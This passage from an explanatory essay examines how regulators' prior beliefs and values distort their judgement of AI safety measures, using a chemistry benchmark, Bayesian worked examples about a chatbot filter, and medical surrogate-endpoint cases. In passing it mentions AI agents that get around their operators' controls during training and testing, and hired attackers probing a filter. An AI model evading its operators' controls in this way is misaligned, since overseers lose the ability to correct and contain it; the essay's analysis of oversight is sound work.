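# How regulators' background commitments can distort the evaluation of AI safety measures

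## What background commitments are and where they enter an evaluation

A background commitment is a belief, value or habit of judgement that a regulator holds before evaluating a measure and does not normally reconsider during the evaluation. Regulators in every field have them. In artificial intelligence (AI), they affect how regulators judge safety measures, which are the rules, tests and technical safeguards meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Examples include a law that requires developers to report accidents and a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas.

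For example, a house buyer who believes that builders did better work a century ago will see a crack in an old wall as harmless settling and the same crack in a new wall as shoddy construction. Her belief may well be right, but she isn't checking it when she looks at the crack. A second buyer with the opposite belief could see the same two houses and choose the other one.

In AI oversight, a common background commitment is the assumption that people will adopt AI whatever harm comes with it. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compares reports from US state legislative committees with research on technology governance, finds that this assumption underlies an approach to regulation that looks neutral. An official who holds it will ask how to make an automated welfare-screening system less harmful, but probably won't ask whether the welfare office should have the system at all.

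Two people can share a goal and still differ in their commitments. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak gives an example from the 1990s, when a US banking regulator had to decide whether late fees on credit cards counted as "interest". If they did, a bank would be free from the fee limits of every state except the one where its card business was based. One argument for counting them was that it would make credit cheaper. Kwak expects an official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets to be more open to that argument than one who sees himself as a defender of the "little guy", even if both want ordinary people to be better off.

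No evaluator can work without background commitments, because she would have to decide anew each time whether a death matters more than a delay. These commitments become a problem when they distort an evaluation by influencing a part of it where they have no legitimate role. For example, an official's dislike of a rule might make the evidence for it seem weaker to her than it is.

### The four steps of an evaluation

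An evaluator has to decide which risks to guard against, what counts as success, and how much proof to demand, and then interpret the results. Background commitments can enter at any of these steps, and a recent test of chemistry knowledge shows how.

DualChem is a test of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the test's subject as "dual-use" chemistry, where the same procedure could be used for good or bad purposes. Suppose officials want to use DualChem to judge whether developers' safeguards against chemical misuse work.

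Regulators who use this test have already chosen which risk to examine. They could have spent the same money testing for wrong medical advice or biased hiring software.

Next they need to define success. They might count how often a model refuses to answer, or measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what the person already knows. Scale's researchers also checked whether models answered more readily when a question carried high benefit and low risk. They expected this pattern but did not find it.

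Background commitments also affect how much proof an official requires. One official will accept scores on written questions, while another will want to see novices do better in a laboratory, which takes far longer to show.

Finally, background commitments affect how officials interpret the results. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they answered roughly half the questions correctly, with the best scoring about 67 percent. Even when the models identified a question as potentially dual-use, they answered it in most cases. Two officials can read these figures correctly and still disagree about what they mean. One who worries about chemical weapons will conclude that the safeguards don't hold. A colleague who worries about holding back science could reply that a source which is wrong half the time is of little use to an attacker, and that chemists want the product to answer chemistry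 questions.

*Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) uses the drafting of the European Union's AI Act as an example of this kind of disagreement. Technical benchmarks, civil-society reports and industry impact assessments were all public, and people used the same material to argue for everything from prohibition to voluntary governance. The paper contrasts precautionary actors, who focus on the worst case and irreversible damage, with promotion-oriented actors, who focus on the most likely outcome and the downsides of delay. This contrast is a simplified model that explains how such a split can arise, but it doesn't prove that this one arose that way.

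The order of the steps also matters, because if officials leave a risk out at the start, they will have no results about it to interpret later, and nothing in the finished evaluation will look wrong.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A regulator can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is turning down, or never considering, a measure that would have worked, and a false acceptance is adopting or relying on one that does not work.

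Medicine has the longest experience of trading the risk of approving bad products against the risk of rejecting good ones. Marín Penella (2024), in *The Epistemic Policies of Anti-Ageing Medicines in the European Union*, describes how the European Medicines Agency treats a new drug as dangerous and ineffective until the company proves otherwise, normally with randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. Between 1999 and 2014, only 36 of 795 applications won approval without such trials. This strictness keeps useless and harmful drugs off the market almost entirely. It also shuts out some good ones, because a small firm may have exceptional early results but no money for the large trials needed to confirm them.

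Regulators' mistakes are easier to see when they approve a bad drug than when they reject a good one. Patients who take a bad drug fall ill, and doctors, journalists and courts can connect the illness to the drug. This is why thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects and deaths, led to changes in drug law. When regulators reject a good drug, the patients it would have saved die of the disease they already had, and no one can identify them. The rejection also tends to stop the research that would have exposed the mistake.

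There are exceptions. A false acceptance may also stay hidden, because a safeguard against an event that happens once in fifty years can be worthless for decades and still appear to work. And a false rejection becomes obvious when a disaster happens in one country but not in a neighbour that adopted the measure.

A strict regulator who rejects a drug keeps a possibly dangerous product away from people, but one who rejects an AI safety measure leaves the AI system in use without it. Demanding more proof that a safety measure works may therefore increase the danger, even though it feels cautious. Marín Penella cites work by Carl Cranor on a similar problem with toxic substances, where strict standards of evidence lengthen assessments and leave the public exposed to possible carcinogens in the meantime.

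### Who evaluates AI safety measures

As of late 2026, several separate bodies with unequal powers evaluate AI safety measures. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, so it judges whether a developer's risk assessments, model tests and security precautions satisfy the law. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and their safeguards but cannot forbid a release.

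Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Much of its work is on voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that it and two security agencies issued ten practices for developers whose AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls during training or testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House has finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models.

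US states evaluate safety measures when they legislate. California and New York, for example, have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators, including the non-profit METR and companies such as Scale AI, do much of the hands-on testing, usually with access that the developer grants.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) sorts the leading US proposals into four kinds. Under disclosure, a developer must reveal facts about a system; under registration, it must enter the system on an official list; under licensing, it needs permission to operate; and under auditing, someone checks the system against a standard. Evaluators also judge technical safeguards inside the systems, such as filters, and tests of what a model can do.

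### Five commitments in AI oversight

These bodies do not agree on what AI regulation is for, and neither do the people who advise them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Asked which goals would serve the public interest, the experts gave 14 different answers. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Five commitments cover most of these views, and an official may hold more than one.

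**Innovation first.** Slow rules also harm people, by delaying or preventing treatments and services. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract political pressure from every established group whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, media companies, the healthcare industry and universities. Those groups could use safety rules to protect themselves from competition.

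**Catastrophic risk first.** Regulators mostly learn by studying accidents, which they can't do if nobody survives. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war (cited in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, 2026). On this view, a regulator has to act before the evidence is complete. The danger is that regulators will choose measures out of fear. Guha and colleagues objected to proposals to restrict language models to prevent bioweapons, because browsing Wikipedia gave pointers much like those MIT students had got from chatbots. They suggested that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good. Their comparison concerned the chatbots of 2023 and can't settle how much help a model gives today, but regulators still need to ask where to place the control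 in each new proposal.

A regulator may put present harms and rights first because some people have already lost jobs, benefits or privacy to automated systems, so the evidence exists, and those people often have little influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) recalls a case from the political theorist Langdon Winner. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester, and an estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry disappeared. When an organisation representing farm workers sued, many people dismissed the workers' side as "antitechnology" because they saw machines as neutral tools that could not in themselves do harm. A regulator who starts from rights has a reason to consider such a complaint.

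One background commitment is to put national security first. Governments know things about hostile states and weapons programmes that companies and charities don't, and nobody else has the duty to defend a country. Some of the secrecy this commitment brings also has a sound technical basis. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the test without the general ability it should measure. But secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding faults in the tests governments use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

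**AI as a product to be checked before sale.** The model is drug approval, which became stricter because of thalidomide. On this view, the company has the data and expects the profit, so it should pay to prove its product safe before the public bears the risk. The Associated Press draws a similar comparison with cars, which US government researchers crash into walls to set safety standards. The comparison fits AI badly in one respect. A car does nothing until someone drives it, but the ten practices that CAISSI helped write concern agents that break their limits during training and testing, before there is anything to sell.

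The table lists the errors to expect from an official who relies too heavily on each commitment. These are predictions based on the reasoning behind the commitments, not measurements.

| Commitment | Measures it leads officials to overrate | Measures it leads officials to underrate |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation first | Voluntary standards, developers' tests of their own models, cheap disclosure rules | Licensing, outside audits, limits on where a system may operate |
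| Catastrophic risk first | Tests for dangerous abilities, restrictions on the largest models | Bias audits, appeal procedures, controls outside AI such as those on laboratory supplies |
| Present harms and rights first | Impact assessments, bias audits, rights to an explanation | Tests for abilities that have not yet hurt anyone, containment of AI agents |
| National security first | Closed testing for hacking and weapons knowledge, limits on who may use a model | Published results, independent replication, consumer protection |
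| Product to be checked before sale | One-off tests and certificates | Monitoring after release, incident response, precautions during training |

Some evidence, drawn from the public rather than from officials, suggests that beliefs about risk go together with preferences about rules. In the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents who saw AI as more of a risk favoured safety over innovation more strongly. Left-right ideology predicted rather little, so an official's party may be a poor guide to her commitments.

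### How commitments differ from regulatory capture

A regulator can have a background commitment without being "captured" by industry. Wei and colleagues use that word only when industry influence has produced a policy outcome against the public interest, and a background commitment requires neither such influence nor such an outcome. For example, an official may have put catastrophic risk first since graduate school, without any company's encouragement, and may be right to do so.

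The US centre's reporting line shows why the definition matters. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the arrangement is not yet capture, because nobody has shown a harmful outcome or industry involvement. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured in early 2024, although many were uneasy about how much influence industry had.

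The two ideas overlap when an industry changes what officials believe, which Kwak calls cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Laboratory experiments support the psychology behind this argument. Participants sorted into groups at random trusted their own group more, and people labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, even though the labels were effectively random. Kwak also gives an anecdote from 2010, in which an employee of a bank's regulator told one of the bank's executives, "No, I'm one of you," after the executive mistook the employee for a member of the new consumer-protection agency.

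Conditions in AI favor this kind of influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast technical change and to companies that know far more than the officials who oversee them. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. She found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and that participants cast some forms of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American. Her study shows which ideas lawmakers heard, but it is much harder to show that the hearings shaped what senators believe.

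Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They identified 249 instances of what they class as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, and found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the most common justifications for them. They say the study does not measure how much capture occurs. The belief that regulation stifles innovation is also central for anyone who sincerely puts innovation first, so a reader can't tell where an official got it just from seeing the official argue it. Kwak had already described this problem in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), where he wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

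This difficulty is less serious than it sounds for someone judging an evaluation. Distortion is a fault in the reasoning, so a reader can look for it in the evaluation itself by asking, at each of the four steps, whether the official relied on a belief when they should have sought evidence. An investigator trying to prove capture has to trace meetings, money and careers, and may never finish.

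## When a prior belief informs a decision and when it distorts it

Judging an official's reasoning requires knowing which uses of a background commitment are legitimate. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the mid-twentieth century, because scientists also bring beliefs and values to their evidence. They have traced how these enter the reasoning, and probability theory helps show where in a decision each commitment belongs.

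### Background beliefs turn facts into evidence

A fact becomes evidence for a claim only when someone believes that the two are connected. Helen Longino's *Evidence and Hypothesis* (1979) gives the example of a child with red spots on her stomach. A mother who believes that red spots are a symptom of measles will take them as evidence of measles. If she believed they were a symptom of a stomach disorder, she would take them as evidence of that instead. In another example, two men see a grey hat on a bannister. One believes that only Jones owns a hat of that shade, and the other believes that only Smith throws his hat on the bannister that way. They reach different conclusions about who is in the house, although neither has misread what he saw.

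Officials with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence about an AI safety measure. Suppose a state passes a law that requires AI developers to report serious accidents, and the number of reports doubles in a year. An official who believes developers used to hide most accidents will conclude that the law is working. A colleague who believes they already reported nearly all of them will conclude that AI is getting more dangerous despite the law.

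People rarely notice these connecting beliefs. Longino compares them to the oxygen in a room where someone strikes a match. We say the striking caused the flame and don't mention the oxygen, although the match would not have lit without it.

Even if evidence depends on background beliefs, Longino doesn't think officials can conclude whatever they like. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, she still treats observations and experiments as the firmest grounds for judging a theory, and she argues that criticism from people with different points of view keeps background assumptions in check. This requires a community with public places for criticism, shared standards, and members who can speak with equal intellectual authority, and the community's beliefs have to change in response to what the critics find. The two officials who disagree about accident reports could start by comparing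 old court records and insurance claims with the reports developers made at the time, which would show whether developers used to hide accidents.

### How serious a mistake would be

Even people who agree on what the evidence supports must decide whether there is enough of it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision always involves values. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must judge when it is strong enough to accept or reject one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had wanted to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

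The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 must first accept that it is 0.8, which takes another judgement about whether the evidence is good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but reaches the same conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Jeffrey's objection has less force against regulators in any case, because they must either adopt a measure or go without it.

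Philosophers call the chance of making either mistake "inductive risk". In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas compares an emergency room with a court. Doctors would rather examine many people who turn out to be healthy than send one heart-attack patient home. Courts accept that some guilty people will go free so that fewer innocent people go to prison. Both would be worse at their jobs if they treated the two errors as equally bad.

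Douglas also found inductive risk much earlier in the process than Rudner had. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling every doubtful slide harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, while calling them all cancerous invites needless regulation. An industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. People who grade a chatbot's answers face a similar choice when an answer is too vague to tell whether it would help an attacker. Graders have made many of these choices before a regulator sees the percentage of dangerous answers.

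### Direct and indirect roles for values

If values are unavoidable even in classifying data, we need a way to tell their proper use from wishful thinking. Douglas's *Values in Science* does this by distinguishing two roles. A value plays a direct role when it is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to run an experiment because it would hurt the animals. It plays an indirect role when it helps someone decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Douglas accepts direct roles in choosing what to study and how to study it, but allows social and ethical values only an indirect role in interpreting evidence. On this view, a regulator may demand stronger evidence that a filter works because a useless one would give people false confidence, but may not treat a dislike of regulation as a reason to conclude that the filter fails.

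In *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, Elliott (2011) doubts that anyone can apply this distinction in practice. He considers a scientist who accepts a theory partly because it would improve women's welfare. She might have treated the benefit as evidence for the theory, or she might have required less evidence or interpreted the evidence more favourably. Elliott argues that she often could not tell which she had done, and an observer would know even less. Since most scientists agree that a value is not evidence, she would also have a motive to describe her reasoning in the most respectable way.

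Douglas replies that we can watch how people respond to new evidence instead of trying to read their minds. If a scientist's values only affect how much evidence she demands, new evidence that reduces the uncertainty should eventually change her position. If her position never changes, she either gives extreme weight to avoiding one kind of error or is using her values in place of evidence. Douglas thinks that in either case, people who disagree with that weighting have good reason not to rely on her.

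This reply works well for a regulator who rules on similar measures year after year, but less well for a single decision, where no new evidence may arrive in time. Asking the regulator beforehand what result would change her mind partly solves this problem. A regulator who demands very strong evidence can still describe it, but one who has used a value as evidence may find that no result would be enough.

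Elliott also asks why a scientist should consider only the harm from mistakes and not the benefits of being right. Regulators can answer this objection more easily, because they can consider every consequence, good or bad, when they decide how probable a measure's success must be before they adopt it. But they must not let the consequences change their estimate of that probability. Elliott finds this logical version of the distinction strong, as long as the background assumptions that connect facts to claims stay fixed.

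### A decision in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing evidence, is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.50 therefore gives odds of 1, and a probability of 0.05 gives odds of 1/19. The rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

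A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the measure works than if it does not.

A regulator also needs a decision threshold, the probability of working above which she adopts a measure. Let C_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and C_FR the cost of a false rejection, including the benefits that people lose when a good measure is turned down. If the measure works with probability P, then adopting it has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FA, and rejecting it has an expected cost of P × C_FR. Adopting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which gives this rule:

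adopt when P(works) > C_FA/(C_FA + C_FR)

In an invented example, two regulators are deciding whether to require a filter meant to stop chatbots from helping people make chemical weapons. One is undecided, with a prior of 0.50 that the filter works. The other is a sceptic who has seen many similar filters fail, so her prior is 0.05. Hired attackers then try to get past the filter, and nearly all fail. Both regulators agree that this result is ten times as likely if the filter works as if it does not.

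The undecided regulator multiplies odds of 1 by 10 and gets odds of 10, or a probability of 0.91. The sceptic multiplies odds of 1/19 by 10 and gets 10/19, or a probability of 0.34. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold for adoption is 0.50, so the undecided regulator adopts the filter and the sceptic rejects it.

Neither of them is at fault. The sceptic started from what she knew about earlier filters and gave the trial its full weight. Her prior could still be poor, for example if the filters she saw fail had a different design, and her colleague is free to challenge it. A second, independent trial with an equally good result would bring them closer together, with her at 0.84 and him at 0.99, and both would adopt the filter.

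They can disagree about the facts and still make the same decision. If a false rejection is three times as bad as a false acceptance, the threshold for adopting the filter falls to 0.25, and both adopt it after the first trial.

Now suppose the sceptic lowers the evidence's likelihood ratio to 2 only because she dislikes the result. Her odds become 2/19, a probability of 0.095, and she rejects the filter even at the lower threshold.

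| Regulator | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the trial | Equal costs (threshold 0.50) | False rejection three times as costly (threshold 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.50 | 10 | 0.91 | Adopts | Adopts |
| Sceptic | 0.05 | 10 | 0.34 | Rejects | Adopts |
| Sceptic who marks the evidence down | 0.05 | 2 | 0.095 | Rejects | Rejects |

Real regulators seldom have such exact figures, and the costs of a real rule are much harder to estimate. The law may also set part of the threshold for them. Marín Penella uses the term "epistemic policies" for rules about who must prove what and by which methods, and argues that each set of rules produces its own mix of errors. A drug assessor who insists on a randomised trial may therefore be following her agency's weighting of those errors rather than her own.

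### Four forms of distortion

In this model, beliefs about the measure belong in the prior, evidence in the likelihood ratio, and values in the threshold. Each form of distortion comes from putting something in the wrong place or leaving something out.

The sceptic who marked down the trial counted her prior twice, first as her starting point and again to shrink the evidence. She ended up where a fair reading of the trial would have taken her from a prior of about 0.01. Counting the prior twice also slows her learning. If every trial went as well as the first, she would pass 0.50 after two trials if she read them fairly, but only after five if she counted each at a ratio of 2. An enthusiast makes the same mistake when he treats a weak result as a strong one because it confirms what he expected. Experiments are needed to find out how often officials do this.

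Officials can also hide value judgements inside factual claims. Suppose an adviser calculates that the filter has a 0.34 chance of working. He thinks a chemical attack would be so terrible that the government should require the filter anyway, and he may be right, but instead of explaining this, he reports that the filter "probably works". The minister believes him and cuts the budget for developing a better one. If he had given her the probability and his reasons for a low threshold, she could have required the filter without relying on it. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about their value judgements, which the adviser failed to do. As the rat liver example shows, nobody can separate facts from values completely, but an adviser can at least report how he handled the doubtful cases and how the result would change if he had handled them differently.

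Regulators can also distort an evaluation by choosing the outcome measure to suit their conclusion. Suppose a working filter has a 50 percent chance of doing well on any one measure of success, and a useless filter has a 5 percent chance. A good result on a measure chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 10. But an official who wants the filter to pass might look at 20 independent measures and report the best one. She would find at least one good result 64 percent of the time even if the filter were useless, and almost every time if it worked. Her likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, although she will present it as 10. An opponent can do the same by searching for the one measure on which the filter failed. Regulators still have to use their values to decide which harms to measure, but this doesn't cause this kind of distortion if they decide before they see the results.

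The last form of distortion is to give a possibility zero probability. No evidence can then raise it, because multiplying prior odds of zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. By contrast, six independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a prior of one in a million to about 0.50. Few officials would write down a zero, but leaving a possibility off the list of those considered has the same effect.

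This can lead to a false acceptance as well as a false rejection. Suppose a working filter passes the trial 90 percent of the time and one that doesn't work passes 9 percent of the time, which gives the ratio of 10. Nobody has considered that the filter might work only in English, and all the hired attackers wrote in English. A filter with this fault would also pass 90 percent of the time. If this fault accounts for half the probability that the filter doesn't work, then a filter that doesn't work passes about 50 percent of the time, and the ratio drops to 1.8. The undecided regulator should then put the probability that the filter works at 0.65 rather than 0.91.

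### When a surprising result casts doubt on its source

The sceptic could defend marking down the trial by arguing that a very good result for a type of filter that usually fails is a reason to suspect the laboratory. A sensible person would likewise suspect a thermometer that reads 45 °C in a room that feels cool.

Psychologists call it belief polarisation when people read the same evidence and their views move further apart. Henderson and Gebharter describe the best-known experiment on it, from 1979, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*. People who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read two invented studies, one supporting each side. They appeared to become more divided, although later researchers criticised the experiment's methods. Henderson and Gebharter show that polarisation, which many people have taken as a sign of irrationality, can also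 arise when people begin with different views about which sources are reliable. A person who trusts one study more than the other has good reason to move towards its conclusion.

Officials can also disagree innocently for reasons other than trust. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) identifies cases in which people with opposing views should both become more confident after seeing the same data. The disagreement over the doubling of accident reports could be such a case, because each official holds a different belief about what the reports mean. In earlier simulations, reported in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found that polarisation was relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered. Because they counted models and not people, their result doesn't show how many real disagreements are innocent.

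The sceptic's defence can therefore succeed. Suppose that, before she knew the result, she gave the laboratory only a 41 percent chance of being reliable. A reliable laboratory reports success 90 percent of the time if the filter works and 9 percent of the time if it does not. An unreliable one reports success half the time either way. Overall, the probability of a report of success is about 66 percent if the filter works and 33 percent if it does not. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, the same figure that looked like distortion before.

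The difference is that her prior about the filter had no part in this calculation. If the undecided regulator had the same doubts about the laboratory, he would also have to use a ratio of 2, and his probability would be 0.67 instead of 0.91.

The surprising result also gives the sceptic a reason to trust the laboratory less in future. After the report, her estimate of the probability that it is reliable falls from 41 percent to 15 percent, while the undecided regulator's barely changes. She can use the lower figure when the same laboratory reports on a different measure. But she can't apply it to the report that lowered it, because that would count her prior twice and reduce the ratio from 2 to about 1.3.

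So the defence holds if the sceptic has grounds to doubt the laboratory other than her dislike of the result, for instance if the developer paid for the trial and chose the attackers. She would then have to doubt the trial just as much if the laboratory had reported that the filter failed. A surprising result is also a good reason to look more closely at how the laboratory ran the trial. If she finds that the attackers had only ten minutes each, she has a new reason to give the result less weight. But if she inspects only the results she dislikes, she will miss faults in the others.

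Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out a limit on all such defences. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions she expects to hold later, whatever sources she trusts. If the sceptic expects next year's trials to leave her more doubtful on average, she should be more doubtful now. In the example, a report of success raises her probability from 0.05 to 0.095, and a report of failure would lower it to about 0.026. She breaks the rule if she would count a failure against the filter but a success only against the laboratory. Dorst himself rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, so this limit is open to dispute. A colleague can still usefully ask her how far the opposite result would have changed her opinion.

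Reasonable distrust can also build on itself. *A Bayesian Network Model of Political Belief Polarisation* presents a model in which people infer that a source is biased because they disagree with it, and then give less weight to its later claims. This brings them closer to their allies, whom they trust more, and makes their opponents seem even more biased. A regulator could dismiss one outside evaluator after another in this way, with a plausible reason each time. To check whether her distrust was justified, she would need to compare the evaluators' past findings with what later happened, including on questions where she had no strong view.

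## Choosing what counts as success

A safety measure succeeds if it reduces harm, but the harm may be rare, slow to appear or hard to count. Regulators therefore often judge a measure by a surrogate outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the harm. For example, a town that wants fewer drownings could count the children who finish swimming lessons. The count is useful only if children drown because they can't swim. Officials who hold this belief as a background commitment will treat a rise in swimming certificates as proof that children are safer. They probably won't check whether children who can swim go into deeper water.

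### When a surrogate is valid

Medical researchers have often compared surrogates with what later happened to patients. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, reviewed cases from heart disease, cancer, AIDS and other illnesses, and warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A surrogate must do more than rise and fall with the harm. It must also capture the whole net effect of the treatment on the harm, a condition they take from the statistician Prentice. In simplified form:

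effect on harm = effect through the surrogate + effect by every other route

People who rely on a surrogate assume that the last term is zero or small. A correlation between the surrogate and the harm can't establish this, because the correlation existed before anyone introduced the treatment.

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways a surrogate can fail, and all four could affect a chatbot filter. Suppose regulators want to prevent chemical attacks and judge the filter by how often the chatbot refuses dangerous questions. High refusal rates might go with fewer attacks only because careful companies also report suspicious customers to the police. Raising the refusal rate at a careless company would then achieve nothing. Refusals might also stop one source of help while attackers turn to textbooks. The filter could prevent more attacks than its refusal rate suggests if it also helps the company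 find and close attackers' accounts. Or it could do harm by driving users to a chatbot with no safeguards. Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects like this the most important reason surrogates fail in medicine.

A surrogate can also be valid for one treatment and misleading for another. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, which on average cut cholesterol by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 percent. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and total deaths by 1 percent. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, cut cholesterol by 25 percent and total deaths by 30 percent. So a regulator who has confirmed a surrogate for one safety measure has to check it again for the next one.

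### The heart drugs that stopped irregular beats

Some heart attack survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. Fleming and DeMets report that such irregular rhythms are associated with an almost fourfold higher risk of death from heart complications. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would reduce deaths.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the beats very well. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, explains that the labels covered only immediately life-threatening rhythms and less severe rhythms that caused symptoms. For the less severe rhythms, the doctor had to think the benefits outweighed the drugs' known risk of making some rhythms worse. Doctors also gave the drugs to many people with benign extra beats, while the manufacturers' advertisements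 played down the danger. By April 1989, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the theory directly. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed, 1,727 of the first 2,309. They randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which. Everyone who entered the main trial therefore already counted as a success by the surrogate outcome.

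In April 1989 the trial's safety board found, to its surprise, that more patients were dying on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
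| Irregular rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3 percent of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5 percent on placebo, or one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent.

Nobody would have noticed this without a trial. Deaths after heart attacks are common, so a doctor who lost a patient had no reason to suspect the drug. The national death rate from coronary disease also fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, and the trend didn't visibly change as the drugs became popular and then went out of use.

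The trial showed that the drugs harmed a particular group of patients, and the *Preliminary report* said it was unknown whether the result applied to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later overlooked this limit and avoided flecainide in people with other heart diseases, for whom they had no direct evidence. If so, doctors who had once trusted the drug too much then made the opposite mistake of treating a lack of evidence that it worked as proof that it didn't.

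### Aducanumab and the amyloid theory

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid beta in their brains. Many researchers believe amyloid helps cause the disease, so they expect a drug that removes it to slow patients' decline. Biogen developed aducanumab, an antibody that attacks the clumps, and tested it in two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,640 patients.

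Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 because an analysis of the early data predicted failure. Once more data were included, the two trials had conflicting results. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose worsened 22 percent less than patients on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point dementia scale. In ENGAGE, the high-dose patients did 2 percent worse than those on placebo. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* notes that ENGAGE patients who had received at least 14 high doses did better than those on placebo. The other patients may have received too little of the drug, but the difference could also be due to chance, which is hard to rule out when researchers look for an explanation after a trial has failed. Brain scans showed less amyloid in both trials.

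In November 2020 the FDA put the evidence on aducanumab to an outside committee with 11 voting members. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020) records four votes. Eight members voted that the EMERGE trial, taken alone, was not strong evidence that the drug worked, one voted that it was, and two were uncertain. Seven voted that an earlier, smaller trial did not support the drug's effectiveness, and four were uncertain. Five voted that the drug affected the biology of the disease, six were uncertain, and none voted no. Ten voted that it was not reasonable to treat EMERGE as the main evidence of effectiveness given everything else, and one was uncertain.

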